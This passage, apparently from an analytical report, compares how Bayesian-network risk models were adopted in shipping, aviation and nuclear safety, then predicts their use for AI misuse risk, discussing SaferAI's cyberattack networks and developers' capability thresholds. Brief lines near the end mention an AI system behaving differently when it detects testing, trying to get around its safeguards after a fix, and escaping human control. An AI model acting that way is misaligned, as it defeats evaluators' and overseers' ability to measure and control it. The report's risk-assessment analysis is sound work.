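Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the United Kingdom then each paid a quarter of the cost of a second study, of whether the display was also worthwhile on cargo ships. *Formal Safety Assessment of Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS)* (Fjæreide, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2005) describes the study, which DNV carried out. DNV started in September 2005, did most of the work in November and December, and issued the report on 8 December. It could work this quickly because it adapted the grounding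 network from the passenger-ship study. Its internal review later gave the lack of such reusable networks as a reason for the technique's high cost.

The network represented how officers notice and correct a dangerous course. Electronic charts give them more time, a better view of the surroundings and more efficient chart updates. In the network, these changes reduced the probability of running aground from a dangerous course by about 36%. The analysts applied this reduction to three ships, each needing $75,000 for equipment and training. The last column of the table is a rough check that scales the published benefit down to the recorded frequency of groundings.

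| Ship and route | Groundings a year (network) | Groundings a year (records) | Published benefit | Benefit at the recorded frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large oil tanker, Kuwait–Marseille | 0.070 | 0.0064 | $396,000 | $36,000 |
| Small tanker, Mongstad–Stockholm | 0.12 | 0.0064 | $175,000 | $9,000 |
| Coal carrier, Newcastle–Tokyo | 0.032 | 0.016 | $295,000 | $148,000 |

The display pays for itself on all three ships with the network's frequencies, but only on the coal carrier with the recorded ones. Fjæreide and colleagues say the difference arises because the records leave out many minor groundings and are worldwide averages, while the network models specific routes. These are good reasons to think the last column is too low. But the analysts say their conclusion would hold despite an error of a factor of two to five, and the two tanker frequencies differ from the records by factors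 of 11 and 19.

Other choices lowered the published benefits. The analysts left out any reduction in collisions and counted only the direct cost of oil spills. With a suggested value of $60,000 for each ton of oil kept out of the sea, the large tanker's benefit would have been 3.5 times higher, enough to justify the display even at the recorded frequency.

Saving lives on cargo ships with the display was very expensive, at between $14.6 million and $23.9 million per life. The case for it was therefore based mostly on avoiding ship damage and cargo spills, which are easier to value than a very small change in the risk of death.

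In 2009 the IMO adopted a requirement for electronic charts on most larger ships in international trade, and phased it in from 2012. The studies supported the proposal, but it is unclear how much they influenced the vote, or how much of that influence came from the network. The 36% reduction agreed with earlier research in the industry, and an analyst could have multiplied it by an accident frequency and an average cost in a spreadsheet. The network probably helped most by showing explicitly how the charts would prevent groundings, so that navigators could review the reasoning.

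Shipping could also spread the cost of the analysis over many ships. If, for illustration, a study cost $200,000 and supported a rule for 20,000 ships, it would cost $10 a ship. A chemical plant that commissions a network for its own reactor bears the whole cost. The regulators had also paid for the study, so DNV did not have to worry that they would object to the method. However, this shows only that rule-makers occasionally used Bayesian networks, not that shipowners or crews used them routinely.

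### Aviation

In the Netherlands, a law led to one of the most ambitious networks in any industry. A Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment complex in Amsterdam in October 1992, while the city's airport, Schiphol, was planning to expand. The government already used a statistical model to calculate the risk to people on the ground, but the model relied on general accident rates and could not show which safety measures would help. In 2001 parliament required the transport ministry to develop a model of the causes of accidents and use it to show that more flights would not increase the potential for disaster. In 2003 the law dropped the requirement for this proof but kept the model.

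The result was CATS, the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety, built between 2005 and 2008 by a consortium that was led by Delft University of Technology and included DNV. The developers first drew 33 event sequences, each for a typical accident, and attached fault trees to the events. They then converted the sequences and fault trees into a single Bayesian network. Crew fatigue, for example, can contribute to every type of accident, and one network can connect it to all of them.

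CATS had money, specialists and a regulator that had asked for it, but data were still a problem. According to the Netherlands Ministry of Transport, Public Works and Water Management's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009), the developers had to extract or estimate a few thousand numbers. Accident databases contain failures that ended in accidents, but the developers also needed to know how often the same failures had ended harmlessly and how many flights had no failure. For data on pilots, they used an audit programme that covers normal flights.

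Even so, the data were barely enough to fill in the model, and the developers concluded that "independent quantitative validation is impossible". They could check it only against past changes in safety, other models and expert opinion. They also warned that small errors build up through the layers of a model. For example, if six successive factors are each 50% too high, the result is too high by a factor of about 11 (1.5⁶). They noted that the expert opinions usually used to make safety decisions contain errors too.

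The ministry had Mosleh, Groth and colleagues (2008) at the University of Maryland review the model. At least one student, Singuran (2008), also applied CATS to a practical question. *System level Risk Analysis of New Merging and Spacing Protocols* examines a NASA proposal for landing more aircraft on a runway. More landings would mean more accidents a year unless the risk per flight fell, so planners needed to know how the new procedure would change that risk.

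In January 2010 the Dutch transport minister told parliament that an expert committee considered CATS state of the art and suitable for strategic questions, such as setting priorities for policy and inspections, but less suitable, or unsuitable, for operational ones (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, *Veiligheidsbeleid Burgerluchtvaart*, 2010). The committee also wanted further validation in the Netherlands and abroad, because aviation is international and other countries would have to accept the model. The minister agreed and handed CATS to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, which was to look for international partners.

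Other projects reused parts of CATS, but mostly the parts that were not a Bayesian network. A European project on certifying new aviation technology reused its event sequences and fault trees. Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues (2014), in *Risk models and accident scenarios in the total aviation system*, call it a "great advantage" that these need only a simple set of rules and symbols. They also say that CATS was a source for a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety model, which likewise consists of event sequences with supporting fault trees. The FAA had paid for more ambitious research, including a project whose software, described by the National Academies, connects a Bayesian network for underlying causes to an event sequence and fault trees.

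Safety culture is the sort of shared influence that networks are good at representing. *Risk models and accident scenarios* (Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2013), an earlier and longer version of the European project's work, advised against adding it to the trees, partly because one weakness in an organisation's culture could contribute to several failures at once. The project instead proposed a "modification factor", chosen by experts, which raises or lowers the affected probabilities for a particular organisation.

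This is a reasonable substitute if the experts know the organisation well. Suppose poor culture makes each of two safeguards 1.5 times as likely to fail. If the culture is known to be poor and the safeguards are otherwise independent, multiplying the two factors correctly shows that both are 2.25 times as likely to fail together. The network has an advantage when nobody knows how good the culture is and the analyst has to infer it from failures and audits.

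NLR's more recent work suggests that CATS did not become its standard tool for policy either. In 2024 the ministry responsible for aviation asked NLR whether measures against noise at Schiphol would affect safety. Roelen, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe their approach in *Actualisatie Integrale Veiligheidsanalyse 2024*. For each measure, they judge which of 36 internationally agreed accident categories matter and whether the accident probability would change. Their summary of the approach mentions neither CATS nor a Bayesian network, although Roelen had helped to develop CATS and may well have used what he learned from it.

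They estimated that the measures would reduce the accident probability per take-off or landing by 0.2% to 0.9%. The yearly probability would fall by 2.0% with 475,000 flight movements a year and rise by 0.8% with 485,000. A network might have produced slightly different percentages, but the number of flights would still have accounted for much of the change. The committee had also expected CATS to be most useful for strategic questions about a whole airport, such as this one.

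CATS's developers had warned against expecting quick adoption. They wrote that about 20 years had passed between the first proposal for a causal model of chemical plants, in 1984, and its introduction into Dutch law in 2004. On that schedule, adoption of CATS could take until about 2029. But the later projects had already chosen simpler structures, and LOPA became prominent alongside an international standard only about six years after it was presented at conferences in 1997.

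### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers already use the mathematics that process engineers are said to lack. A 1975 American study of reactor safety used event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of accidents. Reviewers found shortcomings in the study but considered the method the best available. Use of this method, known as probabilistic risk assessment, grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Roelen and colleagues (2014) describe it as well established by 1995 and fundamental to nuclear regulation.

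Fault trees work well for pumps and valves but are less suitable for people, ageing equipment and digital control systems. In *Use of Limited Data to Construct Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Groth and Swiler (2013) tried to improve human reliability analysis, in which an analyst estimates the probability that someone will make a particular mistake, given conditions such as stress or the quality of the procedures. More than 50 methods exist for this, and researchers keep adding to them.

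Several research groups had already built such methods on Bayesian networks. Groth and Swiler, of Sandia National Laboratories, report that neither practitioners in the US nuclear industry nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had adopted any of them. They therefore rebuilt SPAR-H, a method practitioners already used, as a Bayesian network. The network can give an estimate even when the analyst doesn't know some of the conditions, such as the quality of the procedures.

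Their project also had trouble with data. They identified nine sources on human performance in nuclear plants and gained access to six, but the sources recorded different variables and were difficult to combine. They ended up using one set of simulator data, together with SPAR-H itself and probabilities from experts. Simulators can produce many more emergencies than occur in real reactors, so the problem was again mostly incompatible records rather than too few events.

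Software was a smaller obstacle. Groth and Swiler started with Hugin and GeNIe, but neither program could use some of the fixed relationships in SPAR-H when updating the network with new data, so they wrote their own prototype. A national laboratory can do this within a research project, but a plant's analyst would have little reason to when they can already get an answer from SPAR-H.

Researchers have also built networks to estimate how often the software that shuts down a reactor would fail, some of them with NRC funding. The technique suits this problem because software has no parts that wear out at a known rate, and the evidence combines test results with judgements about how carefully the code was written. However, there seems to be no published case of a licence that depended on such a network, and funding research on a method does not mean accepting it in a licence application. Groth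 and Swiler's statement about human reliability is from 2013, so practice may have changed since.

The nuclear case makes a general shortage of people who understand probability a less convincing explanation for the limited use of Bayesian networks. Nuclear plants employ such people, and their regulator routinely reads probabilistic analyses. The case also shows how hard it can be to displace an existing quantitative method. A plant that already has detailed fault trees needs a probability of human error to put into them, and any new method has to supply that number without making the rest of the analysis harder to review.

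### Comparing the fields

| Field | Data | Trained analysts | Regulator's stance | Incumbent method | Adoption of Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety | Few major accidents, little on the conditions behind failures | Few outside research and consultancies | Mostly leaves the choice open | Bow-tie diagrams, LOPA, QRA | Pilots |
| Medicine | Many cases, but inconsistent records | Many researchers, few clinicians | Not among the main reported barriers | Clinical judgement, scoring systems, regression | Little evidence of clinical use |
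| Shipping | Accident records that miss minor groundings | Specialists at DNV | Four governments paid for a study | Accident statistics and expert judgement | Occasional use to support new rules |
| Aviation | Extensive, but barely enough for CATS | A large research consortium | Dutch law required a causal model | Event sequences and fault trees | Trials; later projects reused the trees |
| Nuclear power | Few accidents, some simulator data | Many in probabilistic analysis, fewer in networks | Relies heavily on probabilistic analysis | Fault trees and event trees | None in US human reliability practice by 2013 |

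Medicine has many events and aviation had a supportive government, yet neither adopted Bayesian networks widely, so neither condition was enough by itself. Comparing the five fields cannot show which of the four obstacles (cost, expertise, data and regulatory acceptance) matters most. Even if each obstacle could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five fields can cover at most five of them. The fields also differ in other ways, such as how quickly people have to decide and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

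The cases are not independent either. DNV worked on the shipping studies, CATS and several of the process safety pilots, so its habits and staff may have influenced all three. None of the five fields uses networks routinely, so there is no successful case for comparison. The shipping studies come closest, but they had an existing model, a single proposed rule and governments willing to pay, and any of these could explain their relative success.

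## What the record predicts for AI risk models

Since late 2025, researchers have proposed using Bayesian networks to assess the risks of advanced AI, another field with rare disasters and little data. One aim, for example, is to estimate how much more damage criminals could do with the help of a language model. AI developers mostly test what a new model can do and add safeguards if its abilities exceed a set level. A Bayesian network would also estimate how likely harm is and how large it would be.

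### Nine networks for cyberattacks

The most detailed proposal comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, presented nine networks, one for each type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails, through gangs that encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom, to government agencies that steal secrets. Each network estimates the damage from one type of attack:

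damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a company's network, moving from one computer to another and stealing data. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

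Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, each attempt has three steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.04, so the gangs carry out 80 successful attacks a year, causing $40 million in damage. If a language model raised the second probability to 0.6 and attracted another 50 gangs, the annual damage would be $90 million.

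This is very similar to LOPA. From the victim's point of view, each step of an attack succeeds when a safeguard fails.

The network's starting variable is the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can solve. Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve a given task but nothing harder. An analyst can then enter a new AI system's score and calculate the expected damage.

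Murray and colleagues needed about 900 expert estimates to build one network, which models ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The network has ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had about 50 estimates to make. The experts worked alone, discussed their answers, and then estimated everything again. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence.

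For the other eight networks, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They had it play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine networks, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, which covered espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies. It fell partly because the language model's estimates implied that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of an artefact in how those estimates expressed uncertainty.

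The networks calculate the average of an uncertain quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the estimated cost of an attack without AI ranges from $1 million to $21 million, with $2 million most likely. The average is $5 million. If the language model's estimate has the same most likely cost but ranges only from $1 million to $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. AI would then seem to have reduced the damage by 60%, although the most likely cost has not changed.

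Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the networks could still help set priorities, such as which step of an attack to make harder first. The seven teams that analysed the same ammonia plant also agreed much more on rankings than on frequencies.

### What the networks leave out

These networks do little that a spreadsheet could not. After an evaluator enters the benchmark scores, the network multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as Eni's slug catcher network did with its safeguards. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't calculate, for example, how likely one step is to succeed given that another has. It therefore lacks general backward inference.

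It does preserve one kind of dependence, because the software draws all the values for a simulated year from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.1 each, and another gives both 0.5. Averaging each step first gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying each expert's own answers first gives 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The second figure is better, because an expert who thinks attackers are skilled at one step probably thinks so about the next. A spreadsheet simulation can also preserve this dependence.

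The modellers left out other dependences on purpose. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), they advise against including steps whose outcome would change the path of the attack. In a discussion of the online post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of them explained that they treat all parameters as independent because modelling the links would require still more estimates from the experts, and it was unclear whether the benefit would justify the extra work.

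The number of possible links grows faster than the number of factors: five factors form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, where they describe a workshop with 22 experts, and add that assuming the factors are independent is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Because there were so many possible links, the AI modellers gave up much of what distinguishes a Bayesian network from LOPA. Process engineers find networks expensive for the same reason.

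### "Used effectively" in the chemical industry

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), suggests using Bayesian networks to set limits. A network would calculate the probability that a cyber risk has become "intolerable". Its variables might include the quality of the attack messages an AI system writes, the skill of the attackers and the strength of the defences. A developer could then see which new ability would bring the risk closest to the limit, or which defence would reduce it most.

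According to the white paper, Bayesian networks "have been used effectively" to manage risk in fields with little data, including the chemical industry. The paper's only example from that industry is a 2013 study by Khakzad and colleagues, who used a network to model domino effects, in which an accident in one part of a plant sets off others. The study is good evidence that a network can represent this type of accident, but it doesn't show that an operator used one to decide how far apart to build its tanks.

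The evidence on adoption contradicts the claim if "used" means routine use by companies. In the same year as the domino study, DNV's specialists called the technique "still rare" in the company's risk services, and three years later Weber and Simon described it as not fully accepted in industry. The pipeline projects with MARV would have been a better example, because companies supplied the data and paid for some of the work. For shipping, the study of electronic charts that supported an international rule would have been stronger evidence than the research on ship collisions that the white paper cites.

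Jackson and colleagues conclude from such examples that the step from traditional risk management to AI may be smaller than people thought. The chemical industry's experience gives little support for this, because two decades of published Bayesian networks have not led to routine use there.

The white paper also makes the alternatives look weaker than they are. It says that Monte Carlo simulation, in which software repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs, typically needs historical data, but SaferAI's modellers had just run such simulations on experts' estimates. The white paper is more careful about the difficulties of networks, warning that someone has to keep revising a network's structure as well as its numbers, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in the reports that supply the data.

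### What developers and regulators rely on

Developers base their safeguards mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what an AI system must be able to do before stricter measures apply. The white paper compares the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. Four of them show how little they have in common with a risk calculation:

| Developer | What the AI system would have to do | Number in the threshold |
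|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give "sufficient uplift" to high-impact attacks to cause additional harm at severe scale | None |
| Meta | Find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find | One month |
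| Magic | Make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure | Ten times |

None of the four includes a probability of harm. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but the company later removed that test for unknown reasons. In September 2026, the workshop paper still described developers' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

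Developers also report a new AI system's test results in a model card or system card, and Anthropic has included Cybench scores in some of these. The main input to SaferAI's networks is therefore already public for some AI systems, but a developer can compare a Cybench score with a threshold without using a network.

Developers would also need a risk limit to compare a network's result with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with American aviation, where failures that prevent a safe landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, and with British nuclear power, where a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable. AI has no comparable limit. If a network gave a 2% chance that a new system would cause $1 billion of damage in a year, the developer would still have to decide whether 2% was too much.

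Many developers instead ask how much risk a new system adds to what already exists. This can hide a gradual increase. If each of eight successive systems added 10% to the existing risk, every step might look acceptable, but the total risk would more than double (1.1⁸ = 2.14). A model that estimated the total, even roughly, would show this increase.

The law mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. Jackson and colleagues say that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts have not agreed on any. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a developer can express its risk estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A Bayesian network would therefore be acceptable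 in principle, and so would a much simpler assessment.

American state laws are similar in this respect. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessments of risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. As the workshop paper describes it, the law sets no numerical limit on how probable such harm may be. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

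Murray and colleagues don't report any developer using their networks to decide whether to release an AI system or in a document for a regulator, and such use would go against their own advice about the numbers. A developer could have built a private network. But the public evidence on Bayesian networks for AI so far consists of proposals and demonstrations, roughly as it did in process safety when the first papers on using them there appeared.

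### Cost and expertise

In process safety, the cost barrier to Bayesian networks came partly from the large stock of conventional risk analyses that consultants could reuse cheaply. AI developers have no such stock, so their alternative to a network is the capability tests they run anyway. A network takes more work than the tests alone because someone also has to estimate how test results translate into harm.

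Language models might make those estimates cheaply. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that the models could produce thousands of estimates quickly enough to keep up with changing threats, if their forecasting skills extend to estimating risk. An auditor could also repeat the procedure, which is difficult with a panel of busy experts.

The best available test compares the language model's answers about ransomware attacks on small companies with those of the nine human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the model's.

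Moderate differences can produce such a gap because the network multiplies them. If the language model's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the human estimates, its estimate of the total damage would be one-eighth as high.

Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth. The language model sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense. But one human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The test shows that a language model can imitate a panel of experts fairly well on probabilities but much less well on quantities.

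Workshop participants disagreed about using language models this way. One concern in the workshop paper is that the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose danger they are supposed to measure. Another is that policymakers may trust human experts more, even where a language model forecasts equally well. Cheaper estimates would therefore lower the cost barrier but make the results harder to defend.

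Updating the networks could take little work for a while. Developers may release a new AI system within weeks of the last one, while a panel of experts can take months to produce its estimates. SaferAI's networks depend on test scores rather than on a particular system, so an analyst only has to enter the new scores. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that tests in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, and experiments comparing people with and without AI, are more comprehensive but quickly become obsolete.

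This advantage ends when an AI system can solve the hardest task. The network then gives the same result for that system and every better one, until somebody chooses harder tasks and asks the experts again. The workshop's participants also raised this problem of saturated benchmarks. A relief valve may change little in 20 years, so a process engineer's estimates can stay useful for far longer.

AI risk modeling also faces a shortage of experts, but of a different kind. AI developers presumably employ many people who can learn to build a Bayesian network, but nuclear power has long had such people and they mostly kept their existing methods. People who understand both AI and the relevant type of attack are scarcer. Only about a fifth of the specialists Murray and colleagues approached took part, and the workshop paper also describes people with both kinds of knowledge as rare.

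Like DNV's internal review, the workshop paper is a useful source because it records criticism from people with good reason to want risk modelling to succeed. Its authors, who include people behind both the Berkeley and SaferAI proposals, report doubts about whether complex networks are worthwhile with the current data. They also warn that risk modelling and AI testing lack the resources to keep up with new risks.

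### Data

A developer can test software far more often than an operator can test a valve. If an AI system succeeds in 30 of 1,000 attempts at the same hacking task, its estimated success probability is about 3%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 4%. In the earlier example, a site with 50 similar relief valves needed 12 years for about 300 tests. Some inputs to a Bayesian network for AI risk could therefore be much better than their equivalents in process safety.

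But the most important inputs describe what happens outside the laboratory. A benchmark shows whether an AI system can exploit a particular flaw, but not how many criminals would use the system, whether a company's staff would notice the attack, or how much a victim would pay. SaferAI's modellers had to ask experts about these. The workshop paper adds that an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

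Records of real attacks have the same gap as records of leaking valves. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved, so an analyst can't tell whether attacks with AI succeed more often. Attackers also rarely publish their failures. The comparison will become harder as more criminals use AI for ordinary work, because few attacks without AI will be left to compare with.

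Cybercrime at least happens often enough for some predictions to be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that if a network predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, reviewers can go back and look for the mistake. This check is only rough, because estimates of losses from cyberattacks vary widely and defenders may have improved in the meantime. MARV's predictions could also be checked, because an inspection could measure the corrosion.

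The data problem is at least as bad for the worst AI risks as it is in process safety. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

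The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and about 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help to show which figure was right. A Bayesian network could divide the risk into smaller steps, which might be easier to estimate, but it wouldn't provide more epidemics to check the total against.

### Regulators and reviewers

The clearest difference in favour of networks is that AI regulators have not spent decades reviewing LOPA studies, so they have less reason to expect a particular calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could require developers to model their risks and have independent experts audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with set limits before allowing a system onto the market.

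The history of nuclear power shows how such a requirement could create demand. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that experts recognised in 1966 that a molten core could break through the containment of a large reactor. Regulators then had to argue that this was improbable enough, which required probabilities. When work began on the study published in 1975, one adviser asked whether they dared to attempt it "till we really know how". The regulator partly rejected the results in 1979, but the method remained in use, and reviewers could now criticise specific numbers and assumptions.

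The nuclear example supports quantitative analysis in general rather than Bayesian networks in particular, since the regulators got their probabilities from fault trees and event trees. The American pipeline regulator also encouraged probabilistic models, but this didn't make Bayesian networks routine. An AI regulator that asked for probabilities might receive estimates made by multiplying a few numbers in a spreadsheet.

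Yes-or-no thresholds would probably remain as well. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, but not the chemical industry, and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. A developer could therefore have to estimate its risks and also stop at a fixed threshold, whatever the estimate.

Somebody would also have to review the networks. In a small test, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot badly wrong inputs, but the test had only one reviewer, and he was looking for errors in the numbers. He didn't have to find a missing scenario or decide whether the arrows were right.

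### Attackers who adapt

A network of fixed probabilities is less reliable for AI misuse than for equipment failure. Improving an alarm doesn't make a relief valve more likely to stick, but an attacker may respond to a better defence by choosing another route.

Suppose attackers can get into a company by phishing, which works 20% of the time, or through a flaw in its website, which works 15% of the time. They choose phishing. The company then trains its staff, which cuts phishing's success rate to 10%. The attackers switch to the website, so the share of attacks that succeed falls by only a quarter, from 20% to 15%. A network that contains only the phishing route would have predicted a fall of half.

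An analyst can add the attackers' choice to the network, but has to know what they want and which routes they know about. Over a longer period, attackers and defenders respond to each other, so the analyst would need a dynamic network. If that network repeats ten variables for each of 12 months, it has 120 variables, and the analyst also has to estimate how each month's attacks affect the next month's defences.

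SaferAI's networks leave out new defences and assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. Both choices tend to make the estimated damage too high. But the nine scenarios don't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the total damage could be higher than the damage from all nine combined.

Murray and colleagues give the Cl0p gang as an example of how quickly criminals change. The gang used to steal copies of its victims' files and encrypt the originals, but increasingly it only steals copies. A Bayesian network of its earlier attacks would include encryption as a necessary step, so a defence that stopped encryption would appear to stop the attack. A similar problem could arise with an AI system that tries to get around its safeguards, because a fix that worked in one test might lead it to try something else in the next.

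### Simple rules will probably come first

If regulators or developers start requiring likelihood estimates, they will probably begin with a method that has a few factors and fixed categories. Wisakanto and colleagues have already proposed one candidate, which multiplies the probability that an AI system has a dangerous ability, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. The assessor chooses broad bands instead of exact values, then places the result in a table with ten levels of risk.

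With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, the probability of harm is 0.0009, or about one in a thousand. A reviewer can check three numbers on one page, as with LOPA. Such a short calculation would also suit the workshop participants who thought more detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

The prediction would be supported if, by 2030, at least two leading developers routinely published likelihood bands for their new AI systems and derived them from written rules. It would be wrong if developers came to rely on large Bayesian networks for these decisions first.

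The prediction depends on somebody with influence asking for a likelihood, because developers might not otherwise adopt any method for estimating one. They already use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, and OpenAI moved away from numbers when it removed its productivity test. A published estimate could also embarrass a developer, since a 1% chance of a disaster sounds bad even if the alternative is worse.

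### Networks may survive inside other methods

If AI developers do use Bayesian networks, they will most likely use them within a larger assessment, to estimate one number that depends on several connected causes. Risk OMT does this for leaks on offshore platforms. AI developers could use a network to estimate how often two safeguards fail together, such as training that makes a language model refuse dangerous requests and a separate program that blocks harmful answers.

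Suppose each of two safeguards fails in about 1% of attempts to get around it. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of attempts. But if 1% of attempts use a trick that defeats each safeguard half the time, and each safeguard fails in only 0.5% of the other attempts, each still fails in about 1% of all attempts, while both fail together in about 0.25%, 25 times as often as if the failures were independent.

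A developer can measure the effect of a weakness shared by two safeguards, unlike the effect of poor maintenance on a reactor. In 10,000 attempts, it would expect both safeguards to fail together once if they were independent and about 25 times if they shared the weakness. The result could go into a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to release. Murray and colleagues already expect risk model results to serve as evidence in safety cases.

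Developers would be adopting networks in this way if their safety cases or system cards regularly included a small network for one such probability and relied on ordinary tests and written arguments for the rest of the assessment. The prediction would be wrong if developers instead used one network for the whole path from an AI system's abilities to the resulting harm.

The best argument against this prediction is also that tests are easy to run. A developer that can count 25 double failures in testing doesn't need a network to estimate how often they happen. A network becomes more useful when there are more safeguards (with five, there are 26 combinations of two or more failures) or when the developer wants to know the effect of a change before making it. But it may often be easier to make the change and rerun the tests, so this prediction is less certain than the one about simple rules.

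### Shared values, templates and a willing reviewer

Bayesian networks probably won't be used more widely until there are published input values, a common template and a regulator prepared to review the result. LOPA's guidebook gave engineers tables of values, but someone building a network for AI risk today has no table that gives the chance that a criminal gang gets past a company's first line of defence.

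Some of the parts exist for cyberattacks. MITRE ATT&CK gives modellers a common list of steps, and SaferAI has published some of its estimates for others to criticise. According to the workshop paper, groups could share sections of networks, but there is no equivalent of ATT&CK for biological weapons or for AI systems that escape human control. If this prediction is right, networks for cyberattacks should spread before networks for those other risks.

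If the prediction is right, a standards body or a group of developers will first publish default values for the steps of common attacks. Then at least two developers will use the same template, and a regulator will publish instructions for checking it. Several developers will use Bayesian networks routinely only after that. If they do so earlier, each with its own private values, the prediction is wrong.

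LOPA's history is evidence against this order, because several companies had working versions before CCPS published shared values in its 2001 guidebook. The same could happen in AI if one developer built a useful network and others copied it. But the early versions of LOPA needed only a few numbers, and a company could try one on a single scenario without convening a panel of experts for months.

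The values may also go out of date too quickly to share. CCPS took eight years to publish its guideline with the new default for relief valves. At that speed, an AI committee would publish values for systems no longer in use. It could tie the values to test scores, as SaferAI did, but would still have to revise them whenever the tests became too easy or attackers changed their methods.

A regulator's support might not be enough either. If an AI regulator required risk models, developers could still keep the list of scenarios and drop the network, much as later aviation projects did with CATS.
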